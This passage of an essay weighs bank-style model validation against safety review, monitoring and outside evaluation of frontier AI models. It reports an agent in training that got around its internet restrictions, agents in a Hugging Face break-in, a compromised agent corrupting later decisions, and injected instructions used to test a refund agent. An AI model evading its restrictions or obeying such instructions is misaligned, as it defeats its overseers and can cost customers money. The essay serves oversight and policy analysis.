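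METR had also relied on experience after release in the Opus 4.6 sabotage review. It would have been less confident if the model hadn't been in public use for weeks without a major incident. By the rule of three, four weeks without an incident can rule out only rates above 39 a year. Those weeks are better evidence about the model's abilities, since many users could have discovered something unexpected. But a reviewer deciding before release would have had neither kind of evidence.

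In May 2026, METR reported on the danger of AI agents intentionally causing harm inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, after testing internal models and reading their reasoning. In October, it reported gaps in the systems OpenAI used to monitor its agents.

### Whether reviewers can stop a release

OpenAI set out its current review rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and again before any release to customers. If the evidence falls short of the company's standard, OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In September, OpenAI had described safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability makes it hard to argue as rigorously about AI as about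 aircraft or reactors.

These reviews are internal. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, may examine the decision at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject them. The group may have plenty of expertise, but it is less independent than a bank supervisor would want, and its standing depends on executives who also want to release the model.

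A review before release would also have come too late for the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents ran mainly on a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses this incident to argue that evaluators should work inside companies with the same access as employees. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that such assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising serious concerns.

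On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI, examining whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

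The developer decides what access to give, and sometimes what the public may read. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's entire review of Opus 4.6, although its publication check changed only one minor point. A veto is a serious weakness even if a company never uses it, because outsiders can't tell whether the reviews they see are typical. METR wants future checks to cover only confidential details. Participants in its report on the four companies could approve which private evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. Apollo has secured the right to explain publicly the limits on its work at OpenAI, so readers will at least know what it couldn't examine.

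Payment is probably a smaller threat to a reviewer's independence than access. Banks pay the staff who validate their models, and fees from the nuclear industry cover most of the NRC's budget, but a reactor operator can't choose another regulator if it dislikes the NRC's findings. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free computing credits. It still needs the companies' permission to see unreleased models, and a company that found METR too critical could invite another evaluator next time. OpenAI's pilot has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which help when an assessor hopes for a job at the company, but they don't remove the incentive to please the company in order to be invited back.

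No public evidence shows that an outside reviewer has stopped or delayed the release of a leading AI model. OpenAI's own monitoring led to its autumn pause. On 20 September, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, staff stopped the job after two and a half hours, and OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. METR's sabotage reviews of Anthropic's models took place after those models were already in public use, so METR could get a safety argument corrected but could not delay the models' release.

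## Whether bank-style validation still means anything here

A reviewer can find the weak points in a safety argument and still have no outcomes to check its conclusion against. People in and around bank supervision disagree about whether such a review counts as validation. Some think bank-style validation doesn't fit this kind of AI, and that using its vocabulary would mislead people. Others reply that the 2011 guidance already told banks what to do when data are missing. Another approach is to focus less on predicting how a system will behave and more on limiting the damage it can do.

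### The case for dropping the word

A loan default model predicts a target variable, whether the borrower defaults, that the bank can later check. A chatbot's answer has no such target, and it isn't a number, which SR 11-7 required a model's output to be. A developer can supply a forecast by claiming, for example, that at most one serious attempt in a million will succeed, but the developer has no outcomes to compare with it. If the developer calls the model "validated", it relies on the credibility that banks gave the word by checking thousands of forecasts against results.

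Mike Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, thinks AI doesn't fit frameworks such as model risk management, according to StationLM's *Banks Can't Wait on AI, Former OCC Chief Hsu Says* (2026). Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, made a similar point in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, saying that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that AI "may require a different approach". Neither was discussing catastrophes, and Hsu thinks banks now run a bigger risk by adopting AI too slowly than too quickly. Still, their objection has more force for harms that must never occur, because a bank can't test for those by counting outcomes, as it can with complaints about a customer-service chatbot.

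*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, warns that AI committees and lists of approved tools can make matters worse by seeming to address a risk that nobody has dealt with. It notes that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit. The Nimrod's safety case gave the same kind of false assurance. But the piece also calls for banks to produce evidence that an auditor can check, so it argues against empty validation without showing that validation has to be empty.

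### What the 2011 guidance said about missing data

Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that lacks the data to validate a model fully should report to senior managers and also reduce the risk. In its covering letter, the Federal Reserve wanted the bank to pay even more attention to the model's limitations when deciding whether to use it. The bank should then adjust the model's output, restrict its use, rely on other models or approaches, or add other "compensating controls".

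The letter's procedure ends with people who know what evidence is missing deciding how to use the model. The letter doesn't say that the model then counts as validated. Making an informed decision is a more modest aim than proving the model right, and an AI developer can achieve much of it.

Restricting use is one remedy that carries over well, since a developer can limit a model's most dangerous biology functions to researchers it has vetted. A second AI can monitor the first, though it may share the first one's faults. Adjusting the output is harder. A bank can double a default estimate to be safe, but there is no equivalent safety margin for a paragraph of text. The developer can only build the margin into its decisions about the model, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it applied stricter safeguards to a model it hadn't shown to be dangerous.

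The Federal Reserve also called validation an important check in good times, when estimates of risk "can become overly optimistic". Years without an AI catastrophe are such a period, so on this view the lack of failures is a reason to examine a model more closely.

The 2026 guidance has a narrower version of the clause. The Federal Reserve and OCC accept that a bank may urgently need to use a model before finishing validation, and suggest limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime. Outcomes analysis will never be finished for a harm that must never occur, so the restrictions would have to be permanent, or last until some other kind of evidence justified lifting them.

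### Limiting the damage instead

Suppose a bank lets an AI agent pay refunds to customers. The bank may not know how often the agent will make a serious mistake, but it can program its payment system to reject any refund that is above $5,000 or would take the day's total above $2 million. If those limits hold, the bank can't pay out more than $2 million in a day through the agent, whatever the agent does, even if someone has tricked it. Staff can test the limits by trying to break them. The best argument for controlling consequences is that the bank gets a firm upper bound on its loss without having to estimate any probability.

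The OCC takes much the same approach in Bulletin 2026-54, the framework for examiners that it issued on 4 November. Following an executive order, the OCC now calls AI "super intelligence", so the term includes ordinary systems. It suggests that banks could tighten controls as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. The technology's sophistication matters less, since a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

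Under the framework described in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank ranking its uses of AI by risk may consider how serious each decision is, whether it can be reversed, how it affects customers and how much the system can do on its own. Monitoring may cover both average performance and "low-frequency events that could cause material harm". For riskier uses, the bank may test whether it can detect a failure, contain it, suspend the system and recover. European and US regulators are scrutinising banks' ability to recover from serious disruption, according to Ofonagoro's *Banks Are Embracing AI* (2026).

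The OCC is right to single out rare events, but monitoring for them doesn't establish how often they happen. If the agent makes five million payments in a year and none is disastrous, the rule of three still allows up to three disasters a year. Monitoring is mainly useful here for catching the first disastrous payment early enough to reverse it.

The OCC says its bulletin creates no enforceable standards, and banks aren't expected to use it even to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks also don't have to define a separate risk appetite for AI, so a bank can satisfy its examiner without stating what chance of a disaster it would accept.

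Limits on individual agents also don't cover the agents' combined effects. When several agents work on one process, each one's output becomes another's input, and a mistake can spread even if every agent stays within its own limit. American Banker cites a finding by the company Galileo AI that one compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours. A bank with ten refund agents therefore needs a limit on their combined payments.

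### What regulators have left open

By early December there was still no public sign of the request for information on AI that the OCC (2026) had announced in April. The OCC had repeated the promise in a May report that listed "validation challenges" among the problems of advanced AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). Regulators may be cautious partly because the technology is changing fast. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June that formal guidance could quickly become outdated, and that regulators would probably rely on broad principles for now.

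Patrick Harker, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia until 2025, thinks examiners can manage without new rules. His September article, *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026), argues that they already have tools for making sure AI systems operate safely. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have similar tools. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners the same month. Harker's view is persuasive for payments and lending, which examiners inspect anyway. It doesn't help with biological misuse, because a bank examiner has no reason to ask an AI developer about pathogens.

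Several critics think the federal agencies have left too much unsaid. American Banker supports their decision to drop a framework that didn't fit but thinks it was risky not to replace it. Stanley (2026) stresses in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to confront the risks. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, describes some model risk specialists as relieved to see the rules adjusted to risk but worried by the silence on generative AI.

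An examiner's template also needs some authority. The Federal Reserve and OCC say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the 2026 guidance, though they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap other recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

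CRA describes international approaches as increasingly divergent. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles, in force since May 2024, cover models with qualitative as well as quantitative output, so they can apply to systems that produce text. Canada's banking supervisor explicitly includes AI in a guideline due to take effect in May 2027. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that cover both generative AI and agents. All three are broader than the American guidance on model risk, but they apply to financial firms, not to the companies that develop the most capable models.

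### Whose losses count

Banking guidance is also limited because it counts harm to outsiders mainly through what that harm costs the bank in compensation, fines or lost business. This would remain true even if the agencies brought generative AI back into the guidance. The Federal Reserve and OCC now define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". The 2011 definition referred only to adverse consequences, although its examples were a bank's losses, poor decisions and damaged reputation. Bowman says the Federal Reserve is giving priority to the problems that cause banks to fail.

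This works tolerably well for many banking errors, because a customer who loses money can complain or sue, but it works badly for a mass-casualty attack. If a model helps someone kill 500 people and investigators never discover its role, the developer pays nothing. On a purely financial measure, the attack is then less serious than a billing error that costs the company $1 million.

Contracts can weaken the link further. American Banker notes that AI vendors commonly cap their liability to a customer at 12 months of fees, and that since 1 January insurers have been able to use standard terms excluding generative AI from general liability policies. The vendor can usually best repair the model, yet it may bear little of the loss. A developer that uses the banks' method for catastrophic harms should keep the three parts of validation but replace this definition of risk with one based directly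 on deaths and injuries.

### A refund agent and a biological attack

The agent that pays refunds and the chatbot that might help a novice make a pathogen can both go through the three parts of validation, with very different results.

Reviewers can assess the refund agent's conceptual soundness by listing every system it can reach and checking that its test cases resemble the bank's real customers. They can also hide an instruction in a customer's message, such as a request to send the money to another account, and see whether the agent follows it. For the chatbot, they have to judge an argument about people as well as software. That argument may depend on a novice's lack of laboratory skill, the strength of the safeguards, or how much the novice could learn elsewhere.

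Reviewers can also use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, which the Federal Reserve and OCC now accept as evidence of soundness. As of late 2026, researchers can identify many of the concepts active in a large model and connect some of them to its behaviour, but they can't fully explain why it acts as it does. They might find signs that the refund agent treats a customer's message as a command, or that a chatbot recognises a dangerous request and answers anyway. This evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on the model's descriptions of itself.

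As in red-teaming, finding nothing is much weaker evidence than finding something, because the tools may miss something that is there. Even someone who understood the chatbot perfectly wouldn't know whether a novice could carry out its instructions in a laboratory.

Formal proof gives much greater certainty, but about narrower claims. It shows mathematically that a program always has some stated property, and a computer can check each step. A bank could prove that its payment software never releases more than $2 million in refunds a day, whatever the agent requests. The proof doesn't require anyone to understand the agent. But it can't show that each refund goes to the right customer, because that depends on facts outside the software. It also offers no protection if the agent has a second login that bypasses the limit.

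A chatbot's developer could similarly prove that no text reaches the user until a filter has approved it. Such a proof might have exposed the programming error in Anthropic's first jailbreak trial that let the model keep writing after the classifier had flagged its answer. AI has made proofs much easier to write, but they still couldn't show that the filter recognises every dangerous answer, because nobody has a mathematical definition of dangerous help with biology.

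The gap is wider for ongoing monitoring. Suppose one refund in 10,000 is wrong and, as in the earlier illustration, one query in a hundred million begins a serious attempt at mass murder. Suppose also that both systems have the same monitor, which flags 99% of harmful cases and only 0.1% of harmless ones.

| | Refund agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a day | 20,000 refunds | 1 billion queries |
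| Harmful cases | 2 | 10 |
| Harmful cases flagged | About 2 | About 10 |
| Harmless cases flagged | About 20 | About 1 million |
| Chance that a flagged case is harmful | 1 in 11 | 1 in 100,000 |

One clerk can check 22 refunds a day and may recover the money from the wrong ones, but no team can investigate a million people a day. The developer can do better by looking at whole accounts instead of single queries and by blocking doubtful answers automatically, though this means refusing many legitimate users. It can't take back an answer that someone has already read. The bank can therefore control consequences by limiting the loss after the agent makes a mistake, whereas the developer has to act before the help reaches the attacker, because other people control most of what happens next.

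Outcomes analysis works better for the refund agent than for a trading model. The agent handles 20,000 refunds a day, or five million over 250 working days. If the bank claims that at most one in 10,000 is wrong, it should expect no more than about 500 errors a year. It could reject any agent that makes more than 537. That rule would wrongly reject about 5% of agents that only just met the claim, and would catch more than 99% of agents with an error rate 20% above the claimed limit. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so a single bug that misdirects 300 refunds should count as one incident. The bank also has capital to absorb the errors while it collects the data.

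For the biological attack, the developer can compare its forecasts of refusals, test scores and the filter's error rates with the results, but it has no attacks to compare with its forecast of attacks. It can truthfully say that it has validated its filter against a stated set of requests, or its access controls against a stated set of intrusions, but it shouldn't say that it has validated the model against helping someone commit mass murder. Following the 2011 guidance, it could more honestly say that it couldn't complete that validation, told the people responsible what was missing, and restricted the model's use accordingly.
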